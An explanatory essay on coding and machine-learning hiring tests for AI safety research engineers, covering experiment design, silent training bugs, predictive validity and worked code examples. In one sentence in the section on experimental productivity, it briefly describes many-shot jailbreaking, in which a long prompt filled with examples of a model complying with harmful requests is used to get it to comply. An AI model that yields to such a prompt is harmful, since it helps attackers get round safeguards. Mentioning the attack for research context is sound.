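# Coding and machine-learning engineering assessments for AI safety research engineers

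## What safety research engineers do and what a hiring test has to predict

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behaviour. Much of it is experimental. A team trains or prompts a language model, measures what the model does, and compares the result with what the team expected. Research engineers build, run and debug the code for these experiments, and often help design them and analyse the results. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, at independent organisations that study dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI models, such as Apollo Research, METR and FAR.AI, and at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

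Employers test applicants for AI safety research engineering jobs. Some of the tests are short, timed programming problems, which the wider software industry has long used in hiring. Others imitate machine-learning research. Judging either kind of test requires a fairly exact idea of the work, and a single small experiment illustrates most of it.

### One experiment, from question to result

Suppose a team suspects that teaching a chat model to flatter its users also makes it less truthful. Before anyone can test this, the engineer has to decide which model to use, which flattering replies to train it on, and what will count as less truthful. For example, the engineer might fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, chosen set of examples) on 1,000 gushing replies to users' poems, then check whether it agrees more often with false statements about history.

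In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez (2025) list questions they ask before starting empirical work, including what result they expect, whether learning it would be useful, whether one model and one dataset would be enough to start with, and whether they are changing too many things at once. An engineer who skips these questions can spend a week getting a result that doesn't answer any particular question.

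The engineer next decides how little to build. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment research at Anthropic and outside it, recommends trying simpler methods first. The engineer starts by sending the model 10 to 100 messages by hand, then adds examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt, a few at first and later many, and then samples several answers and keeps the best. Fine-tuning comes after that, and reinforcement learning, which needs more computing time and more complicated code, is a last resort. In the flattery experiment, the engineer could paste ten gushing replies into a prompt and ask the model about history the same afternoon. A null result would be inconclusive, but a large effect would justify the fine-tuning run.

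Fine-tuning can introduce silent bugs, which let the program finish normally but produce a wrong number. A researcher commenting on Hughes and Perez's post lists several. The engineer may forget to shuffle the data, so that the "first 1,000 examples" are not a random sample. They may leave out the formatting that the model's developers used to separate the user's words from the model's, or the marker that shows where an answer ends. They may also try only one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the model. If the rate is far too low, the model barely changes and its agreement with false statements stays flat. The team then concludes that flattery does not spread to other behaviour, even though the model never learned to flatter. The commenter recommends trying several rates, for instance 0.00001, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, and reading some of the training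 transcripts.

A silent bug does more damage than a crash, which wastes only minutes, because it invalidates the run and everything that colleagues have since built on it. Hughes and Perez warn that one bug can mean rerunning days or weeks of results.

Some checks take little effort. Perez recommends confirming that the test loss is lower than guessing would produce. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over examples it did not train on. With two possible answers, guessing gives each a probability of 0.5, so the loss should fall below −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A model still at 0.69 after training has probably learned nothing. Perez also looks at accuracy, because the two measures sometimes give different results.

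Engineers also have to plan around how long experiments take. Perez advises keeping frequently repeated runs under about 16 hours, so that the engineer can start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and write the next experiment during the day. A 30-hour run won't finish by the next morning, so the team gets a result every second day at best. Ways to shorten a run include using a smaller model, shorter answers or fewer test questions.

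However, a result based on fewer questions is easier to misread. Suppose the original model agrees with 20% of the false statements and the flattering one with 24%. With 300 statements, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points (roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation), so the rise could easily be noise. With 1,000 statements, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and the rise begins to look real. Perez, from experience, gives similar numbers, treating 300 examples as the minimum and 1,000 as fairly safe.

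Even a solid four-point rise might have a different cause from the one the team hoped for, because fine-tuning on anything at all might make this model more agreeable. The engineer can test that by training a second copy on 1,000 plain, honest replies to the same poems and comparing the two copies. In its job posting *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025), Apollo Research listed as a key requirement the ability to identify alternative explanations for a finding and test them.

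Finally, somebody else has to understand the result. Perez notes that leaving out one or two details about how an experiment ran often makes the result uninterpretable, and that a supervisor may not see the clarification for another twelve hours.

### Experimental productivity

Experimental productivity is how quickly and reliably a person turns research questions into trustworthy results. The definition includes both speed and trustworthiness because they trade off against each other. An engineer who reports ten results a week, three of them affected by unnoticed bugs, may well be less valuable than one who reports five sound ones.

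The best-known weighting of the parts of this work heavily favours speed. Perez gives 70% to getting ideas to work quickly (45% for implementation speed and 25% for the ability to get things to work), 20% to driving the direction of the project, 5% to clear communication, and 5% to everything else. In his example of doing well on the first item, a collaborator discusses an idea with him one day and reports the next day whether it worked. Being right has no separate entry, though parts of it appear elsewhere in the list, such as in diagnosing failures and choosing good measures.

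These weights are one supervisor's, for experiments on language models, and Perez explicitly excludes interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. A mentor in that field, commenting on Hughes and Perez's post, says the time between experiments there is often a few minutes or even seconds. Perez also thinks most people can reach a good standard on these criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice, and says his own implementation speed was poor half a year into research. This is a problem for hiring tests, because a candidate's skill may be quite different a year after the test.

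Writing production software is a related but different skill, because production code has to keep working for users and for colleagues who will maintain it for years, while much experimental code has to answer one question and may never be run again. Hughes and Perez distinguish a "de-risk mode", with quick notebooks and little review, from an "extended project mode" with code review, automated tests and shared modules. Perez spends about 75% of his working time in de-risk mode. He and his colleagues used a notebook of about 50 lines to first try out many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. But sloppy code causes serious problems once a project grows, so part of the skill is noticing when to switch to extended project mode.

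Research engineering is also close to research science, and teams divide the two differently. In its 2026 *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, the AI Security Institute separates them clearly. Research scientists pick the questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions, while research engineers build the systems and are responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for another team that year required "good research taste" only of scientists. A third team, in the institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement, wanted engineers who would help to design experiments as well as run them. METR does not divide the roles. Its March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, asked for a mixture of "research science", "research execution" and software engineering, and did not require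 every applicant to have all of it. The title "research engineer" therefore covers rather different jobs, and a test that suits one team may be a poor fit for another.

The daily work has also changed since Perez wrote down his weights. In January 2025 Hughes and Perez found Devin, an automated software engineer, promising but not yet seamless; it had got stuck on a wrong version of Python. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* is one researcher's first-person account of working with AI agents. By 2026 the researcher was handing them whole experiments, which they ran from start to finish on rented hardware before returning a report. Reviewing that work took more of the researcher's time than anything else. For a complex result, the researcher asks the agent for a single file that reproduces the main finding, then reads it from top to bottom and runs it. The AI Security Institute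 now requires both engineers and scientists to supervise AI agents and verify the quality of their work. The definition of experimental productivity is unchanged, but more of the effort now goes into posing the question and catching silent bugs, and less into typing code.

### The tests and the order in which candidates meet them

A coding screen is a timed, automatically scored programming test that candidates take before any interview. In an algorithm interview, the candidate solves short, self-contained problems about data structures and algorithms in a live session, often in the style of the practice site LeetCode. In a machine-learning implementation exercise, the candidate writes part of a model or its training procedure. In a debugging exercise, the candidate finds and fixes faults in someone else's code. In pair programming, the candidate and interviewer work on the same code together.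 A take-home task is longer, usually with a limit of several hours, and the candidate does it alone. Some employers add a work trial, in which the candidate does real work with the team for days or weeks. A work sample is any test in which the candidate does part of the actual job.

Employers combine these quite differently. Yong and Joseph, a machine-learning researcher and a programme manager at the nonprofit Constellation, write that AI safety interviews have no standard form, unlike software interviews, and vary between teams within one organisation, though most still include ordinary technical rounds. The sequences below come from Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo*, METR's *Careers*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for its Model Transparency team, and Anthropic's 2025 advertisement for its Fellows Program, which pays people to do supervised safety research for some months.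 The table adds FAR.AI's sequence for research engineers.

| Employer | Date | Published sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fellows Program | Applications to 17 August 2025 | Application and references; 90-minute Python screen; 55-minute coding interview without machine learning; 15-minute research discussion and 5-hour take-home with 30-minute review |
| Apollo Research | Undated | Application review; 30-minute call; take-home of 2 to 2.5 hours; typically three 60-minute role-specific interviews; 60-minute leadership interview |
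| FAR.AI | Undated, August 2025 or later | 72-minute programming assessment; short call; two 1-hour interviews; paid work trial of 1 to 2 weeks |
| METR | Undated | Some or all of: code screen; take-home tests; technical interviews; behavioural interviews; in-person trial of about 2 days |
| AI Security Institute, Model Transparency | Applications to 7 June 2026 | CV review; screening call; technical assessment; research interview; behavioural interview; interview with senior leadership |

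The order of the tests matters as much as their contents, because only applicants who pass one stage reach the next. Applicants to the Anthropic programme had to pass two general coding tests before they were assessed on a research task. Apollo Research starts with a take-home test that resembles the daily work, and its 2025 job advertisement ruled out LeetCode-style interviews. Someone who is slow at general programming puzzles but careful with experiments would probably do better at Apollo. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page is less specific, listing one or two skills assessments that recruiters adapt to the role.

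### What it means for a test to predict

These employers are in effect relying on different predictors, and correlation is the usual measure of how well a predictor works. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when scores on one measure rise in exact proportion to scores on another, and 0 when the two have no straight-line relation. Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score at hiring and a later measure of job performance.

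In this example, which uses invented numbers, five engineers took two tests when they applied. A year later, their supervisor rated their experimental work from 1 to 5.

| Engineer | Test A | Test B | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cai | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Dee | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Eli | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The formula compares each person's distance from the average on the test, x, with the same person's distance from the average rating, y:

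$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Every average in the table is 3. For test A, multiplying each person's distance from the average test score by their distance from the average rating gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The squared distances add up to 10 for the test and 10 for the ratings, so r is 8/10, or 0.8. For test B, the products add up to 3, and r is 0.3. An employer with one place to fill would have hired Eli based on test A and Cai, a middling performer, based on test B.

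More generally, if test scores and performance are linearly related, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on a test with a validity of 0.3 will on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above average. Choosing people by such a test is better than picking at random, but it will still lead to many mistakes. Five people are far too few to estimate validity reliably. If Ana and Ben had swapped scores on test B, its validity would have risen from 0.3 to 0.5.

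The question about hiring tests for research engineers is whether a general test or one built around machine-learning work correlates more highly with the quality and speed of applicants' later experiments. The same applicants have to take both tests because correlations depend on who is in the sample. Among people whom an employer has already selected, for instance, scores differ less and the correlation usually shrinks, an effect called range restriction. Both tests also have to be compared against the same measure of later experiments, because a test that predicts tidy production code very well could still be poor at predicting who will notice an untrained model.

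A machine-learning test can include the steps where engineers lose time. But it also rewards people who happen to have used the right library before, and a capable newcomer may close that gap within months. A general coding test partly avoids this problem and may capture some of the implementation speed to which Perez gives 45% of the weight, but it doesn't test whether candidates question plausible results.

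## Algorithm interviews and timed coding screens

Candidates in an algorithm interview explain their reasoning aloud as they write code. They work on a whiteboard or in an online text editor and usually can't run the code, according to *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (Bell, Thomas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's example is Two Sum, which LeetCode grades as easy. The candidate gets a list of numbers and a target, and has to find the positions of two numbers that add up to the target.

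For the list 8, 3, 11, 5, 14 and the target 16, the obvious method is to try every pair until finding that 11 and 5 add up to 16. That is fine for five numbers, which make only 10 pairs, but 100,000 numbers make about 5 billion. A faster method goes through the list once and records each number in a dictionary, a structure in which looking up an item takes about the same time however many items it holds.

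```python
def two_sum(numbers, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(numbers):
        if target - x in seen:
            return seen[target - x], i
        seen[x] = i
```

At 8, the partner would be another 8, which is not yet in the dictionary. At 3 it would be 13, which is also absent, and at 11 it would be 5, which comes later in the list. At 5 the partner is 11, which is already in the dictionary, so the program returns positions 2 and 3 (Python counts from 0). If the candidate's code records each number before looking for its partner, the program pairs the 8 with itself and returns a wrong answer.

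Interviewers score more than the code. For *The Tech-Talk Balance*, Ford, Barik and colleagues ran mock interviews at a university and analysed 70 evaluations by interviewers from nine software companies. The interviewers' criteria included talking through the approach, drawing on past experience and holding a conversation beyond the code, though they sometimes varied significantly between companies. On Two Sum, a strong candidate would probably ask whether one number may count twice, give the slow method first, explain why it is slow, and test the fast one on a case like the 8 above.

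However, someone who has seen the problem before can write those six lines from memory and pretend to work them out. It is at least possible to work out Two Sum on the spot, but one of Bell and colleagues' respondents complained that this isn't true of many LeetCode problems, because the best solution depends on an algorithm that took experts years to find.

The topics are closer to real work than critics often suggest. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, checked 945 public practice questions and judged that most tested knowledge with a plausible use in an ordinary software project. That is a low bar, and Romaniuk argues that a test of relevant topics can still be invalid if the employer includes more of them than the job needs or sets artificial constraints.

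### A screen in which the program keeps growing

In some coding screens, the candidate builds a small program in stages, which requires no clever method. Each stage adds requirements, and the earlier functions have to keep working.

Suppose the program is a store for a language model's answers, so that a team doesn't pay to generate the same answer twice. In stage one, the candidate writes functions that save an answer under a key, fetch it and delete it. Stage two adds a function that lists all keys beginning with given letters. In stage three, answers can have an expiry time, after which the store must treat them as deleted. Stage four adds backups, which must preserve each answer's remaining lifetime.

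In the first few minutes, the candidate has to decide what to keep under each key. The quickest choice is the bare answer, and a slightly longer one is a record with room for more fields:

```python
store[key] = answer                # bare answer
store[key] = {"answer": answer}    # record
```

Storing records and storing bare answers both pass every test in stage one, but the choice starts to matter when the task adds expiry times. With records, the candidate adds an "expires" field and one function that checks whether an entry has expired, which the fetching and listing functions can use. With bare answers, the candidate either rewrites every function that touches the store or keeps the expiry times in a second dictionary. The second dictionary is faster to write, but every function then has to keep the two dictionaries consistent. If the candidate saves an answer that expires at time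 10, overwrites it with a permanent one and forgets to clear the old expiry time, the permanent answer vanishes at time 10. Finding the bug could easily take ten minutes. Records avoid it because overwriting an entry replaces the answer and its expiry time together.

Backups add some arithmetic. Say an answer expires at time 10, the candidate's program makes a backup at time 4 and restores it at time 20. The answer had 6 units of life left, so it should now last until 26:

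$$\text{new expiry} = \text{restore time} + (\text{old expiry} - \text{backup time})$$

A program that copies the old expiry time restores an answer that has already expired. Candidates who chose records also need to know that, in Python, a plain copy of the outer dictionary still shares the records inside it, so a function that later edits a record in place silently changes the backup too. But they will probably reach stage four with more time to deal with this.

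### CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment

CodeSignal sells hiring tests to employers, and its Industry Coding Assessment is a growing-program screen. Most of what is public about its design comes from the company itself. In CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021), the sample task is a simplified file-hosting service. Candidates first write functions to upload, fetch and copy files, then a search that returns the ten largest files whose names begin with given letters. File lifetimes come next, and finally a rollback to an earlier moment. The company gives these expectations for the four levels:

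| Level | What it adds | Expected minutes | Lines of code so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic functions | 10–15 | 15–20 |
| 2 | Data processing | 20–30 | 30–45 |
| 3 | New features that require reorganising earlier code | 30–60 | 90–130 |
| 4 | Further extension without breaking anything | 30–60 | 110–160 |

The time limit is 90 minutes, but CodeSignal's expected times for the levels add up to between 90 and 165 minutes, so only a candidate who matches the fastest expected time on every level would finish. CodeSignal tells candidates in its help page, *What are the Industry Coding Assessment (ICA) rules*, that they need not complete every level. It leaves out binary search, dynamic programming and other specialised algorithms. The test also contains no machine learning and excludes third-party libraries, including PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

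Automated tests score candidates' programs. In the sample task, candidates earn partial credit for each test their program passes, and CodeSignal encourages them to submit often. Scores run from 200 to 600, and only someone who submits nothing gets 200. CodeSignal's *What is a Coding Score* explains that levels can carry different weights. The company also warns employers not to base hiring decisions on the separate skill labels, such as "Advanced" or "Developing". A candidate may take the assessment twice in 180 days if an employer sends a new invitation.

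No engineer has to read the code, so good design matters mainly because it saves time later. CodeSignal expects the time saved to be large by level 4, where it considers an inefficient program almost impossible to reorganise within the time limit. *Advice/Preparation for CodeSignal Industry Coding Framework Test & Reflections*, by a former interviewer at the investment firm Two Sigma who got the maximum score with 20 minutes to spare, similarly recommends using records from the start, even when a single value would do.

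CodeSignal's evidence that the test works is weak. Its marketing sheet, *Industry Coding Framework*, calls the score "predictive" and describes an unnamed technology company that replaced its phone screen with the test. CodeSignal reports that the company saved more than 15,000 hours of engineers' time and that the share of on-site interviews leading to offers rose by 45%. The time saving is believable. The higher offer rate means that candidates did better on-site than earlier candidates had, but a stricter pass mark could also have produced that result, and it is not evidence of how well anyone worked after being hired. For safety research, more useful evidence comes from MATS, a research fellowship that has compared applicants' CodeSignal scores with their later performance.

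### Anthropic's screen and Apollo Research's refusal

Anthropic told applicants to its 2025 Fellows Program that most automatic screens are "pretty bad", but that it considered its own 90-minute Python screen "unusually good" and that for some teams the screen gave "as much signal as an interview". It described the content as fairly straightforward coding, with refactoring (reorganising existing code) and new requirements, and no standard algorithms that would be useful to memorise.

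Anthropic did not name a supplier in that advertisement, but anonymous candidates did in reviews on Glassdoor's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellow interviews* page. One, in January 2025, described a CodeSignal test that asked for a file system in four parts. According to the candidate's invitation, clean code didn't matter, only completion, correctness and speed. Another, in November 2025, could not open the next part because of a single failing test. A third, in March 2026, solved three of four parts before Anthropic turned them down. None of these reviewers got an offer, so they may not be typical, but they agree about the format.

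Recruiters use "signal" to mean useful information about a candidate. Anthropic's claim for its screen is more modest than it sounds because it covers only some teams, came without figures, and an interview may itself be a poor predictor of job performance. People who passed the screen still had to take the live coding interview.

Keeping both tests can make sense even if they are equally good. If two tests each have validity r and correlate with each other at c, the validity of their average (with both scores on the same scale) is

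$$r_{\text{average}} = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{2(1+c)}}$$

If each test has a validity of 0.3, their average has a validity of about 0.35 when the tests correlate at 0.5, but only 0.31 when they correlate at 0.9, because the second test then mostly repeats the first. Two general coding tests probably overlap a lot. A research task would overlap less, so it could add more even if its validity were no higher. In September 2025 a Glassdoor reviewer listed an additional 55-minute session on prompting and engineering with language models, which fits that reasoning.

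Apollo Research ruled out LeetCode-style interviews in two job advertisements, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* and *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*. In the first, it also suggested that applicants prepare by building evaluations of language-model agents, which is close to the daily work of its staff.

The two employers disagree less than this suggests. Neither wants candidates to recite memorised algorithms, and they were recruiting from different pools. Apollo asked for experience in empirical research and in steering language models. Anthropic invited people with no machine-learning background, so a test that assumed that background would have shut out many of the applicants Anthropic was trying to reach.

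### The case for general tests

A reasonable version of the argument for screening research engineers with general coding tests runs as follows:

Premise 1: Programming fluency limits how fast a person can run experiments.

Premise 2: A fluent programmer can learn the necessary machine learning on the job.

Premise 3: Automatic scoring is cheap and treats every applicant alike.

Conclusion: Employers should use a general coding test to decide who reaches the more expensive stages.

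#### Fluency and speed

Perez's 45% weight on implementation speed supports the first premise, as does the requirement in Anthropic's advertisement for its 2026 cohorts that fellows can "implement ideas quickly". In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, says that someone who does things 10% faster is 10% more productive.

That is true of a person who does everything 10% faster, but a coding screen measures only coding. If an experiment takes ten hours of an engineer's time, including four hours of writing code, someone who codes twice as fast needs eight. If AI agents write most of the code and the engineer spends only one hour on it, coding twice as fast saves 30 minutes. The premise was therefore stronger when engineers typed most of their own code.

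A more serious objection is that employers may mistake speed for judgment. During a CodeSignal test, a candidate who makes a mistake can submit the program and see a test fail within moments. A silent bug in research, such as the low learning rate in the flattery experiment, doesn't cause a test to fail. The screen therefore rewards candidates for writing the first thing that works and relying on the tests to catch any mistakes, which is a dangerous habit in research.

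The Timaeus researcher's partial reply is that people who work faster make more mistakes but also learn from them sooner. I think they learn only from the mistakes they notice. A better reply is that the screen is only a first filter, and employers can assess judgment afterwards, as Anthropic did with its five-hour research task. But this works only if the pass mark is moderate, because an employer that admits just the fastest tenth will never see how careful but slower candidates handle a research problem.

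The Timaeus researcher also defends strict tests in general, arguing that interviewers have little time to learn about a candidate and that hiring the wrong person usually does much more harm than missing a good one. On this view, LeetCode-style questions reject many capable people, but that is the less harmful mistake. However, a test can reject many good candidates without being any more likely to reject bad ones. A lottery that admits one applicant in ten, for example, rejects 90% of both. Strictness helps only to the extent that the test measures something relevant, and a commenter on the same post argues that algorithms and data structures are at most half of programming skill. The commenter says the rest includes keeping a large program manageable, learning new libraries quickly and writing good tests. The researcher agrees. A growing-program screen tests a little of the rest, though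 a 160-line program is not large.

#### Learning machine learning on the job

Anthropic's fellowship programme offers some evidence for the second premise. In its latest call for applications, Anthropic says that fellows need no PhD, publications or earlier machine-learning experience, and that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a September notice for students, lists strong Python as the main technical requirement. *Our technical hiring process* (2023), from the AI company Generally Intelligent, describes a coding interview that needed no machine-learning knowledge.

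These figures show that the route is possible. They don't separate fellows with prior machine-learning experience from those without it, so newcomers may have published less often or needed more help. Fellows also have mentors, and an engineer joining a small team mid-project may not get six months to catch up.

Learning PyTorch would also not stop an engineer from writing correct code that answers the wrong question. When the flattering model's agreement with false statements rises from 20% to 24%, the team concludes that the model has become less truthful. The code has no bugs, but the engineer never tried true statements. If agreement with those rose from 80% to 84%, the model has become more likely to agree whether or not a statement is true. On an equal mix of true and false statements, it was right 80% of the time before training and is still right 80% of the time (the average of 84%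 and 76%). No automated test would have caught this, because the program did what its author intended.

A machine-learning coding exercise might miss this too. If the employer specifies the measurement and checks the output, the candidate never has to ask whether it was the right measurement. A physicist with years of experience worrying about confounded experiments may spot the missing comparison sooner than someone who has trained dozens of models. The objection to general tests is therefore a reason to add an open-ended research problem instead of relying on coding tests alone, even those that involve machine learning.

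#### Cheap, uniform scoring

Without automatic scoring, an interviewer might spend an hour with each applicant and half an hour writing up the result. A first round with 1,000 applicants would then take 1,500 hours of engineers' time, which is more than a small safety organisation can spare. Automatic scoring also removes differences between interviewers, which seem to be considerable. Bell and colleagues cite figures from interviewing.io, a company that sells interview practice, suggesting that only about 20% of candidates perform consistently from one interview to the next.

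Scores can mean different things even when candidates are scored the same way, because some have practised far more than others. Bell and colleagues' 131 respondents, all preparing for interviews, reported spending a mean of 6.5 hours a week on it, with a median of four. Several described trying to fit preparation around a full-time job. Mroczka, in *How well do LeetCode ratings predict interview performance?*, analysed data from almost 700 interviewing.io users and found a correlation of 0.27 between the number of LeetCode problems they had solved and their ranking in interviews on the site, with little further gain beyond about 500 problems. Mroczka acknowledges that a third factor, such as a university course full of coding puzzles, might explain part of the link.

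Evidence from other kinds of test suggests that practice raises scores. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took cognitive ability tests more than once and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. Gains were larger when people also received coaching or took an identical test again. If practice raised coding-screen scores by the same amount, a pass mark that admits 20% of first-time candidates would admit about 28% of an equally able group that had practised, assuming normally distributed scores.

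Some of that gain may be real skill. The Two Sigma interviewer with the perfect score practised by asking ChatGPT to generate new tasks in CodeSignal's format, one level at a time. Someone who writes 20 small programs with changing requirements will probably write the next one better, both at work and in a test, so this habit is more useful than memorising Two Sum. But the interviewer warns that candidates can train for the test without becoming better engineers, and that senior engineers' projects take hours, days or weeks rather than minutes.

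CodeSignal varies its tasks and limits attempts, which makes it harder to repeat an identical test, but applicants can still practice privately on similar ones. An employer could reduce the unfairness with fairly little effort by sending every applicant the same sample task and its solution a week before the screen.

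## Machine-learning implementation and debugging exercises

Machine-learning implementation exercises usually last about an hour, and candidates often write the code in PyTorch. *ML Job Interviews* (Sapora, 2026) lists what candidates should be able to write from scratch under time pressure, including attention, a whole transformer (the design behind most language models) and a simple training loop. Sapora wrote the guide after accepting a research post at Google DeepMind. It covers machine-learning jobs in general, but Yong and Joseph recommend it to people interviewing for AI safety roles because the ordinary technical rounds are similar.

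### Writing attention

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With d numbers in each query, the formula is

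$$\text{attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. M is the causal mask, which stops a token from using anything later in the text. It adds −∞ to the scores of later tokens and 0 to the rest. A good answer is only a few lines long:

```python
def causal_attention(q, k, v):
    scores = q @ k.transpose(-2, -1) / q.shape[-1] ** 0.5
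    n = scores.shape[-1]
    later = torch.triu(torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool), diagonal=1)
    scores = scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))
    return torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1) @ v
```

Suppose that in "the cat sat", the token "cat" has scores of 0, 0 and ln 2 for the three tokens. The weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 without a mask, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 with one. If a candidate sets the forbidden score to 0 instead of −∞, the function still runs and returns an array of the right shape, but "sat" gets a weight of one third because e⁰ is 1.

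An interviewer may also ask why the formula divides by √d. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the undivided scores have a standard deviation of √d, which is 8 when d is 64. A token whose score is 8 higher than another's gets about 3,000 times the weight, so without the division one token would often get nearly all the weight. Rora, a firm that advises researchers on job offers, publishes a sample answer about transformers that a reviewer rated "average", partly because it omits this reason.

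### Sampling and training loops

A sampling loop generates text. It gives the model a prompt, takes the model's scores for the next token, divides them by the temperature (a setting that controls randomness), and converts them into probabilities with softmax. It draws one token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. If the only two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5.

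Handling several prompts at once is harder because the program has to pad the shorter ones. If the padding goes at the end and the program reads the scores at the last position, it gets the model's prediction of what follows the padding instead of what follows the prompt. Long prompts then produce sensible answers while short ones produce nonsense. In a safety evaluation, a team could mistake this bug for a model that can't do the tasks with short descriptions.

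The training loop is the easiest of these to memorise:

```python
for inputs, targets in batches:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_function(model(inputs), targets)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The backward step computes gradients, which show how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each model parameter increases. The optimizer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. PyTorch adds new gradients to the old ones unless the program clears them, which the first line inside the loop does. If a parameter's gradient stays at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, ten steps of plain gradient descent should move the parameter by 1. Without the clearing line, the steps grow from 0.1 to 1.0, and the parameter moves by 5.5.

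An interviewer can change the problem to test whether the candidate understands the loop. For example, the interviewer might ask for batches of 64 examples when only 16 fit in memory. The candidate then has to divide each loss by four, accumulate the gradients over four small batches, and only then update the parameters and clear the gradients. Someone who has only memorised the five lines will probably struggle with this.

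General coding tests reveal little of this because they specify the correct output, whereas candidates in these exercises have to work out what a correct model would produce.

### Why many faults raise no error

Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, explains that a program with correct syntax can still be put together wrongly, and that such a program usually trains but performs somewhat worse. In one of Karpathy's examples, an engineer flips images left to right to create extra training data but forgets to flip the labels. The network can learn to recognise flipped images and reverse its predictions for them, so it still works fairly well.

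Estimates of the share of bugs that are silent vary with the sample. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reproduced PyTorch problems that earlier researchers had collected. Thirteen raise an error, nine are silent and six are questions rather than bugs, so 41% of the 22 actual bugs are silent. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) cites earlier research that put the share above 60%. Both figures may be too low, since people can't report bugs they haven't noticed.

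No general check can find every silent bug. As *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out, the correct output depends on the operation, the data and the context, so each case needs its own test. The two bugs below need almost entirely different tests.

#### A loss that favours the average

Suppose the team from the flattery experiment trains a small model to score replies for flattery, using people's ratings as targets. The model returns its predictions as a column, with shape (N,1), and the ratings are a plain list, with shape (N). The engineer writes the squared-error loss by hand:

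```python
loss = ((predictions - targets) ** 2).mean()
```

When two arrays have different shapes, PyTorch tries to stretch them to a common shape, which programmers call broadcasting. This is convenient for subtracting one average from every row of a table. Here, however, PyTorch subtracts every target from every prediction and produces N × N differences instead of N. With ratings of 1 and 3 and perfect predictions, the squared differences are:

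| | Target 1 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction 3 | 4 | 0 |

The loss should be 0, but the program reports the average of all four cells, which is 2. If the model predicts 2 for both replies, every cell is 1 and so is the loss. Training therefore moves the model away from the right answers. In general,

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(p_i-t_j)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar t)^2+\text{Var}(t)$$

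where p stands for the predictions and t for the targets. The model can't change the variance of the targets, so the best it can do is to predict their average every time. The loss falls at first and then levels off at the variance, just as it would if the inputs contained no useful information. The team could easily conclude that nobody can predict flattery ratings from these inputs. PyTorch's built-in squared-error function prints a warning when the shapes differ, although it carries on, but the handwritten line prints nothing.

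One of the nine silent bugs in *torchtest2* is a similar error in the accuracy calculation, where broadcasting compares every prediction with every target. If half of the targets are "yes" and half are "no", each prediction matches exactly half of them, so even a perfect classifier gets an accuracy of 50%.

#### A model that can look up the answer

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position of a passage at once. If the passage is "the cat sat down", the inputs are "the cat sat" and the targets are "cat sat down". At the first position, the model should use only "the" to predict "cat". Without the causal mask, it can also use the second position, which contains "cat", so it soon learns to copy the target instead of predicting it.

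In a passage with 1,000 positions, the model can copy the next token at every position except the last. If it copies perfectly and has a loss of 5 at the last position, its average loss is 0.005. That is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 99.5%, which no model achieves on ordinary prose. But when the model generates text, the next token doesn't exist yet, and the model has hardly learned to predict anything without it.

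The loss on unseen passages is just as low, because the model can copy there too. The buggy model would therefore pass Perez's check that the test loss is better than guessing, and an engineer who saw only the loss curve might think training had succeeded.

#### Checks that would find them

Before running each check, a strong candidate says what a correct program would do. Karpathy recommends several of the checks in this table, including training on a tiny batch and replacing the inputs with zeros.

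| Check | Broadcast loss | Missing causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the loss by hand for two examples | Program reports 2 instead of 0 | Finds nothing |
| Train on two examples until the loss is near 0 | Loss stops at the variance of the targets | Finds nothing |
| Train again with all inputs set to zero | Real inputs do no better | Finds nothing |
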